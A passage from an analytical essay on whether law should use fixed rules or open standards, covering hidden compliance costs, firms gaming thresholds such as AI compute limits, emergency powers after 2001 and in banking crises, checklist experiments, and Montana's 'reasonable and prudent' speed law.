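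Fagan and Khan assume that citizens and lawmakers want the same thing, but a company that expects an unwelcome rule next year may hurry to finish its project first. Marco Ottaviani and Abraham Wickelgren studied a related tactic, described in Bocconi University's *When to Step in*, in which companies deliberately make their actions harder to undo, for example by integrating two platforms after a merger. Regulators approved Facebook's $19 billion purchase of WhatsApp in 2014, and by 2020 the US Federal Trade Commission was suing the company over anti-competitive practices. The threat of a later reversal can discipline companies, but it can also deter them from worthwhile projects. Ottaviani and Wickelgren favour deciding beforehand in digital markets, where uncertainty and the cost of reversal are both high. Parisi and colleagues' argument for delay rests on the difficulty of recovering the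 cost of a bad law, so it is weaker when the conduct is harder to undo than the law.

### When only the firms know their costs

A regulator may also want to wait because firms' behaviour can reveal what compliance costs them. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) keeps Kaplow's timing but assumes that each firm knows its own compliance costs and the regulator doesn't. Its example is bank capital, the owners' funds that absorb a bank's losses. More capital makes the banking system safer but costs some banks much more than others, and the regulator has to set one requirement for all.

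If the regulator writes a rule, it has to guess how many banks have low costs. If it uses a standard, it tells banks to take due care, watches how much capital they raise, and then decides how much due care required. Any bank that falls short must raise more and pay the cost of changing course.

Their numerical example, converted to money at $10 million a unit, assumes that high capital is worth $5 million per bank to the public. It costs a low-cost bank $1 million and a high-cost bank $10 million, and changing course costs $500,000. The regulator considers every possible share of low-cost banks equally likely. The average cost of high capital is then $5.5 million per bank, which exceeds the benefit, so the best rule does not require it and produces no gain.

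Under the standard, low-cost banks raise capital at once and high-cost banks hold back. Each bank uses its own costs to estimate other banks' costs, and therefore what the regulator will require. If more than 55% of the banks have raised capital, the regulator requires all of them to do so. Otherwise it requires nothing. The average gain is $760,000 per bank, after subtracting the costs of changing course. It falls to $460,000 if the regulator was more confident from the start that the share was near half, because there was less to learn.

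The $760,000 depends on the banks acting in ways that give the regulator information. With the same figures, all the banks could instead do nothing, and the regulator would then learn nothing and require nothing. In that case, the standard would produce no larger gain than the rule.

A single large bank has more influence, because the regulator will base the requirement on what that bank does. Suppose high capital is worth $7.5 million to the public, the bank has an 80% chance of being low-cost, and switching from low to high capital later costs an extra $7 million. A rule requiring high capital from the start would cost the bank $2.8 million on average, for a net gain of $4.7 million. Under a standard, the bank would start with low capital whatever its costs. Switching would then cost even a low-cost bank $8 million, more than the $7.5 million benefit, so a regulator weighing costs against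 benefits would let it keep low capital.

Standards can work when there is only one bank. If reversing a capital increase is moderately expensive, the regulator can set a lenient requirement after the bank has raised its capital. A high-cost bank will then pay to reverse the increase, while a low-cost bank will keep the capital because reversing would cost more than it saved. This is the best outcome for the public, but it requires the bank to raise the capital first. For some costs, the model also allows an outcome in which the bank never does.

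The few companies that train frontier AI models resemble the single large bank more than the many small ones. If a court or regulator will judge "reasonable care" by what these companies already do, each has a reason to keep its precautions modest, though less of one if it expects its competitors to do more.

### Conduct just inside the line

A more familiar argument is that fixed rules are the ones that invite strategic behaviour, because a firm that knows exactly where the line is can arrange to stay just on the lawful side of it. Kotowski and colleagues left this out by assuming perfect enforcement and no avoidance. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026) calls such conduct boundary compliance and defines it as

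0 ≤ θ − r ≤ ε

where θ is the legal limit, r is the risk of the firm's conduct, and ε is a small margin.

If a law limits a danger directly, a firm just inside the limit is as safe as the law requires, so it is not evading the law. But if the law limits a proxy for the danger, a firm can reduce the proxy and leave the danger almost unchanged. For example, a developer whose model would just exceed a threshold of 10^26 operations with 35 trillion tokens of training data could stay under it by cutting the data to 33 trillion. The public would lose the safety report that the threshold would have triggered, and the model would probably be about as dangerous.

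The developer loses little by this manoeuvre because its model was only just over the threshold. A company planning to use ten times the threshold would have to give up most of its training run to escape. The harm from evasion therefore depends on how many projects fall near the threshold, how easily their owners can move them below it, and whether firms can replace what the law measures with something it doesn't, such as better data.

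*When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* hypothesizes that ordinary updates to a rule can create a cycle of regulatory arbitrage, in which firms adapt to each new limit and regulators respond again. It also predicts that guardrails against harmful conduct near the line will work better than randomization, provided officials can observe that conduct. Such a guardrail might ban structuring a project to avoid the threshold, but officials would then have to judge the developer's reasons, which would bring back some of the uncertainty of a standard.

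Firms can behave strategically under either a rule or a standard. Only a firm large enough for its conduct to influence the regulator can shift a standard in its favor, but a firm of any size near a rule's threshold can avoid the rule by dropping below it.

### Assumptions that fail in an emergency

Laws made in emergencies are harder to correct later. Romano observed in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* that Congress tends to make its foundational financial laws in a crisis. According to *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, Congress usually knows little about what has happened, adopts ready-made solutions that often fit the problem poorly, and then finds them hard to revise because checks and balances protect the status quo. Kaplow's answer to obsolescence works badly under these conditions unless Congress gives an agency the power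 to revise. The legislator in Fon and Parisi's model also needs to estimate roughly how fast things are changing, which is especially hard in a crisis.

According to The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate During a Financial Crisis* (2018), Romano's remedy is to give crisis statutes and the regulations under them an expiry date and an automatic review. The table above overstates the benefit of this remedy because it treats renewal as certain and repeal as impossible. Suppose the legislature has only an even chance of passing anything next year, whether a new rule, a renewal or a repeal. With $4 million of harm in the first year, waiting is worth $1.75 million, the rule with a sunset $2 million and the permanent rule $3.5 million. Gridlock can now let good laws expire as well as keep bad ones in force. With these odds, the sunset is the better choice only if a misplaced line would do more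 harm than a well-placed one would do good.

The option to wait can also disappear. A majority that exists the week after a disaster may be gone in a year, in which case the legislature has to compare a hurried law with no law.

Kotowski and colleagues assume that the regulator already knows how much the public gains from greater care, and their model has no period in which harm could occur while the regulator watches firms. In an emergency, that gain may be the hardest thing to estimate. Compliance costs are probably more uncertain too, which in their model favours a standard, since the regulator has more to learn from what firms do. But the regulator also has less time to learn, and a firm that guesses wrong may already have done harm by then.

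## The dispute over whether emergencies call for fixed rules

Legal scholars have long argued about whether an official who must act without time to learn from firms should follow fixed rules or improvise. The argument intensified after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when the US government detained people without charge, tapped Americans' phones without warrants and used coercive interrogation. Defenders of these policies held that Congress and the courts should defer to the president in an emergency, because the executive branch can act faster, keep secrets and call on trained security staff.

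### The transfusion protocol

Stephen Holmes (2009), in *In Case of Emergency*, answered them with a story from a hospital. His daughter lay in a coma after a fall, and two nurses hurried in to give her blood. One read "Type A blood" aloud from the bag, and the other read the girl's name and "Type A blood" from her chart. Then they swapped the bag and the chart and read both again.

The second reading takes time that the patient may not have. Nurses do it anyway because people in a hurry make basic mistakes, and the wrong blood can kill. Under stress, people freeze, panic, or focus on one danger and miss another, and they are slow to admit that they have gone wrong. Someone with no time to think does better following steps that others worked out earlier. A team can also rehearse fixed steps and teach them to new staff. Hospitals therefore restrict discretion because of urgency, which is the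 usual argument for giving officials more of it. Holmes added that routine leaves room for improvisation, since a nurse who checks the blood by habit can still think about what is unusual in the patient's injuries.

Holmes also distinguished urgency from novelty. A haemorrhage is urgent but familiar, so a hospital can prepare for it. The danger of terrorists obtaining a nuclear weapon was new, but it would last for decades, which gave the government time to consult people and revise its plans. For sudden crises, Holmes recommended rules about what to do, such as washing hands before inserting a stent, and for long crises, rules about how to decide, such as getting a second opinion before major surgery. A legislature may be unable to say in advance when the government should hold someone without charge, but it can require officials to first take steps that make a sound decision more likely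 and a bad one easier to reverse.

Holmes's position is more modest than the hospital story suggests. He accepted that people facing an unprecedented threat should drop any rule that stops them from responding well, and that some emergencies need both rules and discretion. In a 2007 book quoted by NYU Law Magazine, he had already described law as a set of procedures for correcting officials' mistakes rather than a set of rigid rules.

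### Posner's reply

Eric Posner, who had helped develop the case for deference, replied in *Deference to the Executive in the United States After September 11* (2012) that Holmes had the usual analysis backwards. Rules suit situations that recur, as Kaplow had argued, and transfusions recur all the time. Police also have a routine for hostage-taking, in which they clear the area and then make contact with the gunman. But hostage-takers differ, so the routine covers only the first steps, and senior officers have to judge for themselves whether to use force. On September 11 the government had hardly any routine. It did not know how many more attackers were in the country or what they were planning, and nobody had tested a protocol for anything similar.

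Posner also argued that medical protocols are less firm than they look. Holmes had called hand-washing a rule without exceptions, but a nurse should not stop to wash if the tap water is contaminated or the patient is allergic to the only soap. Protocols are presumptive rules, and doctors train for years partly to learn when to depart from them. Workers who want to pressure an employer without striking sometimes follow every rule to the letter so that very little gets done.

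This objection defeats the claim about hand-washing, but it is weaker against the main argument. A presumptive rule still makes the nurses read the label twice when nothing justifies an exception. It works badly, though, if the person it is supposed to keep calm also decides on exceptions, because a panicking nurse may feel certain that this patient can't wait.

Both scholars distinguish developing a rule from applying it. Doctors develop a transfusion protocol at leisure, in large groups and in public, and nurses apply it in a hurry. If governments could work the same way, Congress could help write the rules in quiet times, courts could enforce them in a crisis, and the president would need little discretion at either stage.

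Posner objected that the two stages ran together after September 2001. Officials had good reason to expect more attacks, and the anthrax scare suggested that the next ones might be worse, so the government had to develop new rules while the threat continued. It also had to develop most of them in secret. Patients have no reason to evade a transfusion protocol, but a terrorist who knows how the government listens to phone calls can stop making them. Congress also can't easily judge a policy if the case for it depends on secret intelligence or on another secret policy.

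The Bush administration did write protocols for its own staff, and Posner quoted one from a leaked Justice Department memo on waterboarding. Interrogators were to hold the water 12 to 24 inches above the prisoner's face and restrict the prisoner's breathing for 20 to 40 seconds. Posner thought the problem, if there was one, was that the executive branch alone wrote and revised such rules. The example also shows that a rule can be precise without protecting anyone. The nurses' script protects patients because the people who wrote it were trying to prevent a known error and had seen what prevented it.

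The memo also raises a difficulty for Posner's account of timing. It is dated August 1, 2002, almost eleven months after the attacks. Secrecy might explain why Congress had no part in writing the protocol, but eleven months is longer than many legislatures spend on a major bill.

### Facts and trust

Some of this disagreement is about how often emergencies repeat, which depends on how one describes them. Nobody had seen an attack like September 11 before, but officials had often had to decide quickly, on thin evidence, whether to detain someone. Lawmakers would need to know something about hijackers to write a rule for responding to hijacked airliners. But they could require a second official to confirm each prisoner's identity, or to review each detention within 48 hours, knowing only something about how hurried officials make mistakes. Holmes made a similar point when he replied to those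 who called the threat wholly new that human error was not new.

Fixed rules for national emergencies have less evidence behind them than the script hospitals use for transfusions. Hospitals give blood so often that they can count the mistakes, whereas national emergencies are rare. Researchers have tested crisis checklists in trials with medical teams, but not with cabinets.

The two scholars also disagree about how much drafting can be done beforehand. Posner conceded in a footnote that if al-Qaeda attacked again, the argument for deference would be weaker, because the government knew more about the group than it had ten years earlier. The case for improvising is therefore strongest in the first days and weakens as officials learn. By Posner's own account, the courts gave the executive an almost free hand for at least five to seven years, and ignorance of the enemy can justify at most a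 small part of that period.

People who agreed on these facts could still disagree about who should decide. Posner trusts the president with secret information more than he trusts Congress or the courts, and he expects voters to punish failure, since a government can hide its methods but not a terrorist attack. Holmes thinks secrecy and speed help officials carry out a policy but probably do more harm than good while they are making one. A reader could accept Posner's account of novelty and still want Congress to vote on the new rules after six months, or accept Holmes's account of panic and still want the president to write the checklists.

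Requiring the president to seek a second opinion from inside the government may not be much of a check either, because the president can reject the advice. In 2011 the head of the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the president on the law, warned President Obama that keeping US forces engaged in Libya would violate the War Powers Act. As Posner recounts, Obama preferred the advice of other officials and kept the forces engaged.

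### "Unusual and exigent circumstances"

Financial panics happen more often than attacks like September 11, so by Posner's test they should be better suited to fixed rules. But US law gives officials wide discretion over when to intervene. Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act lets the Federal Reserve, the country's central bank, make emergency loans in "unusual and exigent circumstances" without defining "unusual" or "exigent".

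The law on bank deposits combines a number with an equally open exception. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits up to $250,000 and must normally deal with a failed bank in the way that costs it least. It can do more if following that rule would have "serious adverse effects" on the financial system. Unlike the FAA, which had refused every request for an exception to the pilots' age limit, the bank regulators made a very large exception when Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in 2023. The FDIC used its exception to cover all deposits at both banks, including those above the limit, and the Fed offered open-ended loans to every other bank, which in effect let them guarantee their own deposits. Skinner (2025), in *Financial Stability and Bank Agency Discretion*, objects that Congress had meant the limit to prevent such sweeping guarantees.

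Samer Saffarini, in *Judicial Review of Emergency Powers in Banking and Financial Regulation* (2025), argues that regulators have "cried wolf" by using emergency powers routinely or when there was no real emergency. Bankers and depositors who expect a rescue have less reason to avoid risk (moral hazard), which makes the next crisis more likely. Saffarini looks to the courts for a remedy. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended judges' forty-year practice of deferring to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous statutes. Regulators who expect a judge to ask whether an emergency was real should use emergency powers only in real emergencies. Saffarini would still leave regulators some discretion.

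In a direct response, Rohan Menon argues in *Clarity Before Crisis* (2026) that courts are too slow for this work. Lenders can pull out of a market within hours, and by the time a judge rules, the rescue has succeeded or failed. In 2008 the Fed lent $85 billion to the insurer AIG, which gave up a 79.9% stake in return, and courts were still hearing a shareholder's claims about the deal in 2012.

Menon also worries that the threat of a lawsuit will deter justified rescues along with frivolous ones. Under the major questions doctrine, courts look for clear authorization when an agency claims a power of vast economic significance. Because that test depends on the size of a rescue, not on whether the emergency is real, the biggest interventions would be the easiest to challenge, even though a severe crisis may need a big one.

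Lawsuits may also deter too little. Ostrowski's *Judging the Fed* describes several legal doctrines that impede judicial review of the Fed. If Fed officials doubt that a court would ever hear a case against them, the threat of a lawsuit won't make them more careful.

### Fixing the trigger in advance

Menon wants Congress to define before a crisis which facts allow regulators to act, what they may do and for how long, instead of relying on judges. Regulators would lose the power to act when none of those facts was present. Menon accepts that loss because regulators could act with confidence when any of them was, and banks could better predict what regulators would do. Menon answers the objection that Congress lacks the expertise by saying that it can hire its own specialists, as it did when it created the Office of Technology Assessment in the 1970s. Leaving the details to an agency may not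 put experts in charge anyway, since presidents can increasingly direct what agencies do.

Menon offers two existing statutes as models, but both are less fixed than they look. The Stafford Act, which governs federal disaster relief, lets the president declare a "major disaster" after a natural catastrophe, and lists examples such as hurricanes, earthquakes and droughts. But the damage must also be severe enough "to warrant" federal help, which is a matter of judgement. The act also lets the president declare an "emergency" on finding that federal help is needed to save lives or protect property, a test hardly narrower than "unusual and exigent".

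The second model, the Defense Production Act, requires the president to make four findings before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. The material must be scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and the government must have no other way to meet its defence needs without causing appreciable hardship in that market. By Clermont's test this is a standard, because almost every finding involves a question of degree. The list is still useful because it identifies the questions the president must answer and gives a court something to check. But it does not show that Congress can write a precise trigger for a crisis it hasn't seen.

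To set a precise trigger for emergency lending in a bank run, Congress might let the Fed lend only after a bank with more than $100 billion in deposits had lost 10% of them in a day. Anyone could check whether the condition held. But the Fed could not lend if depositors emptied a dozen smaller banks, or if a large one lost 9% a day for a week. Bankers and their creditors would also know exactly when help would arrive, and could take more risk in the meantime. Posner's contrast between patients and terrorists applies here in a milder form, since banks, unlike patients, can gain from planning around the protocol.

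### The case for leaving the words open

The 2020 pandemic supports the vague wording up to a point. In April, an analysis in Oxford Law Blogs (2020) counted 13 emergency lending programmes that the Fed had started within a month. Eight made short-term loans to financial firms to stop a run, and the other five went beyond the financial sector. The Fed repeatedly had to stretch its authority because Congress had not designed it for such a crisis. A list of triggers based on the panic of 2008 might well have left out a public-health shutdown.

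Lawmakers also suspended limits written in calmer times. *The Federal Reserve and the 2020 Economic and Financial Crisis* found that the CARES Act, Congress's relief law, implicitly suspended several existing restrictions on Fed lending. If lawmakers remove a limit as soon as it binds, enacting it early has not spared them a hurried decision.

Regulators may also ignore the limits. Posner, in *What Legal Authority Does the Fed Need During a Financial Crisis?* (2017), found that the Fed, the FDIC and the Treasury acted without legal authority many times in 2007 and 2008, which exposed the government to lawsuits. Posner concluded that the agencies needed broader and more unified powers. This evidence covers only the rescues that went ahead. Any rescues that officials abandoned because the law forbade them would be much harder to trace, and the public may have been better off without some of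 them.

Vague wording has not discouraged much risk-taking in practice, even though it leaves bankers unsure of a rescue. Money and Banking's *FEMA for Finance* points out that creditors lend cheaply to banks they consider too big to fail because they expect the government to step in. Creditors have kept expecting this under the present open wording. The paper proposes making risky firms insure themselves and making their failure a realistic option, neither of which depends on how Congress words the trigger.

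Several scholars would fix the procedure for using emergency powers but not specify when they can be used. Gordon and Muller proposed a standby fund of $1 trillion that the government could use only if the Treasury, the Fed and the FDIC all agreed. Large financial firms would pay part of the cost in advance, according to their risk. In *Guarantor of Last Resort*, Kathryn Judge proposed letting the Treasury Secretary guarantee debts to stop a panic. According to Money and Banking, this power would be discretionary but subject to procedures and reporting duties. Both proposals rely on Holmes's rules about how to decide, which suit an unfamiliar panic better than a list of events would. But such rules are a weaker check if everyone who must agree fears the same collapse. The FDIC and the Treasury acted together in 2023, and their critics still think they went too far.

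### Laws drafted in calm and enacted in haste

Posner doubted that Congress could do useful work during an emergency. It has no time for hearings, and may vote on a bill that its members have not written, debated or read, as happened with the 2008 bank rescue. Posner and Vermeule, in *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State* (2009), found that Congress responded to both the 2001 attacks and the 2008 crash by giving the executive large new powers. If a committee had already drafted and published a narrower bill, members would at least have had something else to vote for.

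Passing the law before a crisis would be better than only having a draft ready. Gordon and Muller warned that a high-stakes vote during a panic can unsettle markets even if the bill passes, and can be catastrophic if it fails. But a majority may not see the point of a power that nobody needs yet. In that case, careful lawmakers can do no more than prepare a draft.

Posner's objection that the next emergency will be different applies to some parts of such a draft much more than others. Drafters don't need to know what the crisis will be to decide who may use the new power, who else must agree, what officials must put in writing, when the power ends and which court can review it. They can hold hearings on these questions and write precise rules for them. Numbers and lists are riskier. A draft AI law could let an official halt the release of a model for 14 days, with written reasons and a court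 hearing before the time runs out. Those clauses might still be sound five years later, but a compute threshold in the same draft would start to go out of date as soon as the draft was shelved.

If the draft left the number blank, members would have to choose it in the week of the crisis, without any study. It would probably be better to include a figure, record the date and the reasons for it, and have a committee update it every year. Members would then start from a number that somebody had examined. Without the yearly updates, the draft could become one of the ill-fitting ready-made solutions that Romano complained about.

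Legislators could do a quick check before the vote, modeled on the transfusion script. One person would read out each fact the draft assumes, such as how many companies it will cover, and another would read out the current figure. If the two differ, members could change the clause or let an official make exceptions to it for a limited time. Someone other than the official asking for an exception should have to approve it, because the person under the most pressure to act is the most likely to be sure that the rule doesn't apply.

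## Experiments, surveys and field data on how people follow each form

Holmes claimed that people in a hurry do better with steps that someone else wrote earlier, and surgical researchers have tested a version of that claim. In *Simulation-based trial of surgical-crisis checklists*, Arriaga, Bader, Wong and colleagues (2013) studied operating-room crises such as cardiac arrest and massive haemorrhage. A large hospital sees these often and can learn what works, but any one nurse or surgeon may see them rarely and have little practice in handling them.

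Seventeen operating-room teams, from one academic medical centre and two community hospitals, worked through 106 scenarios in a simulated operating room. Each team had a set of crisis checklists available for a randomly assigned half of its scenarios and worked from memory in the rest.

The teams missed 23% of the lifesaving steps when working from memory and 6% when using the checklists. After adjusting for hospital, scenario, learning and fatigue, the researchers estimated that the risk of missing a step with a checklist was 0.28 times the risk without one (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.42). Even at the upper end of that range, the checklists prevented more than half of the omissions. Every team did better with the checklists, so a few weak teams can't account for the average improvement.

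Other simulations had similar results. *Clinical use of an emergency manual by resuscitation teams* reports that checklists raised the number of key items staff performed in a simulated intensive care unit from seven to nine, and that a similar aid cut the share of critical steps omitted in a simulated surgical ward from 33% to 10%. However, Medical Xpress' *Checklists in operating rooms improve performance during crises* (2013) reported the researchers' caution that teams might not follow the steps any better with real patients.

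*Impediments to and impact of checklists on performance of emergency interventions*, a randomized trial that ran simulations in primary-care staff's own workplaces, found that checklists had no significant effect on performance. Many teams struggled to pump air into the patient with a bag and mask, and staff used the adrenaline auto-injector incorrectly 76% of the time. A checklist can remind a nurse to give adrenaline, but the nurse still has to know how to use the injector. A law that requires a company to run a particular safety test has the same weakness if its staff can't do it properly.

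These trials support Holmes on one point, that hurried people forget things they know, but they don't compare a rule with a standard. The surgical trial scored teams on the share of accepted best-practice steps they carried out, and the right treatment was the same with or without the checklist. The trial therefore couldn't show what happens when a checklist is wrong for the patient, or when nobody has written one for the crisis, which was Posner's objection. A hurried legislature often doesn't yet know which steps are right.

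### Why people misjudge vague laws

Most people who obey or break a law are not in an emergency, and they may have strong reasons to read it in their own favour. Economists often assume that a cautious person responds to a vague law by avoiding anything it might forbid. Korobkin's behavioural analysis adds that self-serving bias works against this caution. In one set of experiments, people who read the same facts about a lawsuit thought the facts favoured whichever side they were playing. A driver required to keep to a reasonable speed will probably think his own speed is reasonable.

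If this bias is stronger than caution, a standard will deter both harmful and useful conduct less than economists expect. Korobkin did not settle which is stronger. The answer may differ between a driver, who decides alone and in seconds, and a company whose lawyers are employed to anticipate the worst outcome.

The same bias should also send more disputes to trial under a standard. Suppose a trial would cost the two sides $30,000 in total, and one side expects an award of $120,000 while the other expects $80,000. If the plaintiff expects the higher award, they go to court, because the $40,000 gap is more than the trial would cost. If the defendant expects the higher award, they settle easily, because the defendant expects to pay more than the plaintiff expects to receive. Half of these disagreements would go to trial if errors were random, since each case would be equally likely, but nearly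 all would if errors were self-serving, since the plaintiff would nearly always expect the higher award.

People who know that an accident happened tend to overestimate how likely it looked beforehand, and psychologists have found this hindsight bias hard to remove even in trained, experienced decision-makers. Judges and juries usually decide whether a company took reasonable care after something has gone wrong, so they may find precautions inadequate that were sensible at the time. Standards would then be predictably over-inclusive in practice. A fixed rule avoids this problem. Korobkin thought the bias would distort decisions less where a standard refers to something more definite than reasonableness, such as the usual practice of a trade.

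People also obey laws because they want to do what their community expects, and a clear rule can help or hinder them. A ban on noise above 100 decibels gives a considerate neighbour a definite idea of what is acceptable, which a ban on "unreasonable" noise does not. But that neighbour may then feel free to play music at 99 decibels beside someone's open window, because the limit makes this seem acceptable. A badly placed line can therefore worsen the conduct of people who were never trying to exploit it. Anyone weighing the benefits and harms of a hurried rule should include this harm along with the harm from deliberate evasion.

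Korobkin drew these predictions mostly from general psychology. Feldman and Harel (2008), in *Social norms, self-interest and ambiguity of legal norms*, tested the choice of legal form directly in experiments. Rules and standards had similar effects on compliance when participants had no information about social norms, but different effects when they did.

This result counts somewhat against Kaplow's prediction that people will obey rules better, at least as a general law of behaviour. But Kaplow's reason was that rules make legal advice cheaper, and an experiment on willingness to obey is a poor test of what a company does after paying for advice. The similar effects may also hide a difference too small for the experiment to detect. The result is a better guide to ordinary people who never consult a lawyer. It suggests that lawmakers who want to predict compliance should find out what people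 think everyone else is doing, which is difficult in a new industry with few settled habits.

### Following the words or the purpose

The person applying a rule may not follow its words, even when they are clear. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart asked what a ban on vehicles in a park covers. Lon Fuller replied with the case of a working military truck that local people want to mount in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle, but it doesn't threaten the quiet and safety that the ban presumably protects. The rule is over-inclusive if an official counts the truck as a violation. Letting it in avoids that error, but then people can no longer rely on the rule's words.

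In *An Experimental Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (2020), Noel Struchiner, Ivar Hannikainen and Guilherme Almeida found that both a rule's text and its purpose affected whether participants thought someone had broken it, and that the text had more influence overall. Participants gave more weight to a rule's moral purpose when conditions encouraged a spontaneous answer, and more to its text when conditions encouraged analysis.

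Brian Flanagan and the same three researchers looked at time more directly in *Moral Appraisals Guide Intuitive Legal Determinations* (2023). They ran six experiments with 2,473 people, 293 of them law students and the rest online workers. Participants read about an incident and decided whether the person in it had broken a written rule. In two of the experiments, some had to answer under time pressure and others only after a forced delay. Those under time pressure departed further from the rule's literal meaning, in line with their moral view of the case, than those who had to wait.

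This complicates Holmes's argument. A bright-line rule is supposed to guide people who have no time to think, but these participants were more likely to bend it when they were rushed. An official who must decide at once whether a sympathetic applicant meets a fixed condition may unintentionally treat the rule more like a standard. The surgical teams were less tempted to do this because following the checklist nearly always served the patient's interest. Holmes's nurses also had a partner reading aloud with them, which makes it harder to skip a step unnoticed.

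The comparison is limited because participants judged short stories and faced no penalty for a wrong answer. Their time pressure also had little in common with a legislature's deadline. A member of parliament with three days to consider a bill has enough time to think about what its words mean, but not to find out how many harmless cases it would cover.

A larger project, *Coordination and Expertise Foster Legal Textualism* (Hannikainen and colleagues, 2022), helps to explain why people follow a rule's text. Its studies had 5,794 participants in total and included a survey experiment in 15 countries. Most people relied more on a rule's letter than on its spirit, though the size of the difference varied by country. Legal experts favored the letter more strongly than laypeople did. In a game that rewarded two players for giving the same answer without communicating, participants kept closer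 to the literal meaning. People who disagree about a rule's purpose can often still agree about its words, which is useful when many officials have to reach the same decision separately, as Montana's patrol officers did.

### "Stay at home" and "stay alert"

From March 2020, the British government told people to stay at home, protect the National Health Service and save lives. On May 10, the prime minister, Boris Johnson, announced a new slogan for England, telling people to stay alert and control the virus. In YouGov polling that month, 91% of Britons said they understood what the government was asking them to do with the first slogan, and 30% said the same of the second.

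The gap of 61 percentage points is far larger than anything in the legal experiments, but the wording can't account for all of it. People had been hearing "stay at home" for about seven weeks and had only just heard its replacement. The policy had also become more complicated, because the government was lifting some restrictions and keeping others. Respondents reported whether they thought they understood, and nobody checked whether they were right. Some who disliked the new policy may have said they didn't understand it.

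The slogans also differed from the law. In England, the regulations behind "stay at home" prohibited leaving home without a "reasonable excuse" and gave a non-exhaustive list of examples, such as buying food or exercising. The slogan therefore summarized a standard as if it were a rule. Taken literally, it was badly over-inclusive because it would have kept people from the shops, but most people knew about the main exceptions.

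A government can therefore give the public a simple instruction whichever form the statute takes. The difficulty comes later, when a police officer stops someone on a park bench and has to decide whether their excuse is reasonable. "Stay alert" was unclear even before enforcement, because it named no action to take or avoid. The government soon had to add instructions about limiting contact, washing hands and keeping two metres apart where possible.

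### How Montana applied "reasonable and proper"

Drivers also heard a shortened version of Montana's speed law. Because the signs gave no number, many people outside the state thought there was no speed limit. In Deseret News' *Sky no longer the limit on Montanabahn*, Al Goke, the head of the state's Traffic Safety Bureau, said that Montana had become "a testing ground for people who wanted that freedom". The law's reputation may have attracted the drivers least inclined to take the care it required of everyone.

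Chief Justice Turnage, who dissented in the Stanko case, pointed out that the legislature had enacted the "reasonable and prudent" wording in 1955 and that other drivers had apparently understood it for 43 years. That somewhat overstates their experience, because for about half of those years they also had a numerical limit to go by. Relph (2023), writing for the state's transport department in *Speed Studies & Speed Limits*, noted that Montana got its first statewide speed limit with the national 55 mph limit of 1974 and returned to "reasonable and prudent" only at the end of 1995.

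The statute called for a judgement about everything relevant, but the clause gave no method for weighing the factors it listed. The officer who stopped Stanko used few of them. He inspected the tyres, which looked new, but apparently neither checked the brakes nor noted the car's weight. He relied mainly on his own view of the speed and the road, which was narrow and had no shoulders, with hills, curves and frost heaves (bumps where freezing ground had lifted the surface).

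The judges who reviewed the ticket disagreed about that stretch of road. The majority of the Montana Supreme Court emphasized the dry surface, the light traffic and the good condition of the car, and thought the statute did not clearly prohibit 85 mph there. Justice Regnier, in a dissent that Justice Gray joined, thought Stanko had plainly broken the law, and emphasized the steep hills and the ranch entrances, from which farm vehicles could emerge. The officer had testified that a driver at 85 mph could not have stopped for an obstruction just beyond the crest of a hill.

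They could disagree because whether Stanko's speed was safe depended on how far he could see. The officer had kept him in sight from two to three seconds behind, which at 85 mph is 249 to 374 feet, so Stanko could see at least that far along the road. If a driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard on a dry surface, at 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity, a car doing 85 mph needs about 530 feet to stop. To stop within 374 feet, it could do no more than about 68 mph, and to stop within 249 feet, about 53 mph. On these assumptions, Stanko was going too fast if he could see only the minimum distance implied by the officer's testimony, but he may have been able to see much further on most of the road.

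The majority said that highway engineers normally make such calculations and post the results on signs, and that neither drivers nor patrol officers are qualified to make them at the roadside. Kaplow's argument for doing the work once, in advance, applies here to a single bend. The constitutional reasons were narrower. A criminal law must give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids and give the police at least minimal guidelines, so that they don't enforce it according to personal preference, and the court found that the speed clause did neither.

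The court split four to three, according to Deseret News' *Montana's speed law too vague, court says* (1998), and left other open-ended wording in place. The Flathead Beacon reports that it upheld two other cases against Stanko, for reckless driving at 117 and 121 mph. (The newspaper gives 102 mph for the ticket that the court threw out, but the judgment gives 85.) "Reckless" is no more precise than "reasonable", but few people could drive at 121 mph on a two-lane highway and honestly doubt that they were being reckless. A standard gives fair warning in extreme cases but much less in intermediate ones, where most drivers are.

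Montana then had to write a rule quickly. The judgment came out on December 23, 1998, less than two weeks before the legislature convened. The attorney general immediately said which speed limits he would request, and essentially those limits took effect on May 28, 1999. The Christian Science Monitor's *Montanans may put on the brakes, after all* described lawmakers as starting work on the new law hastily. But as with the pilots' age limit, the work before the final vote had taken longer. A memo published by the Montana Legislature records that the transport department had reconvened a committee in September 1997 to determine whether there was a compelling case for a numerical limit.

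### What the road deaths can show

Montana's yearly traffic deaths don't follow the pattern one might expect if vague wording made drivers less careful, with deaths rising when the state relied on such wording and falling when numeric speed limits returned. The Montana figures below come from federal crash records, except the 2002 figure, which is the Highway Patrol's, as reported in the Havre Daily News' *News you can use* (2003). The national figures are from the Federal Highway Administration.

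| Year | Daytime law on Montana's open highways | Montana deaths | US deaths | US deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Fixed limits until December | 215 | 41,817 | 1.73 |
| 1996 | Standard | 200 | 42,065 | 1.69 |
| 1997 | Standard | 265 | 42,013 | 1.65 |
| 1998 | Standard until December 23 | 237 | 41,501 | 1.58 |
| 2001 | Fixed limits | 230 | 42,196 | 1.51 |
| 2002 | Fixed limits | 269 | 43,005 | 1.51 |

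Deaths fell in the first full year of the standard and rose by about a third in the second, although the law had not changed. (The Christian Science Monitor gives 261 deaths for 1997, which makes little difference.) The apparent effect of the law therefore depends on which years are compared. Deaths were higher in 1997 than in 1995, which would suggest that the standard caused deaths, and lower in 2001 than in 1997, which would suggest that fixed limits prevented them. In 2002, however, after three years of fixed limits, more people died than in the worst year of the standard.

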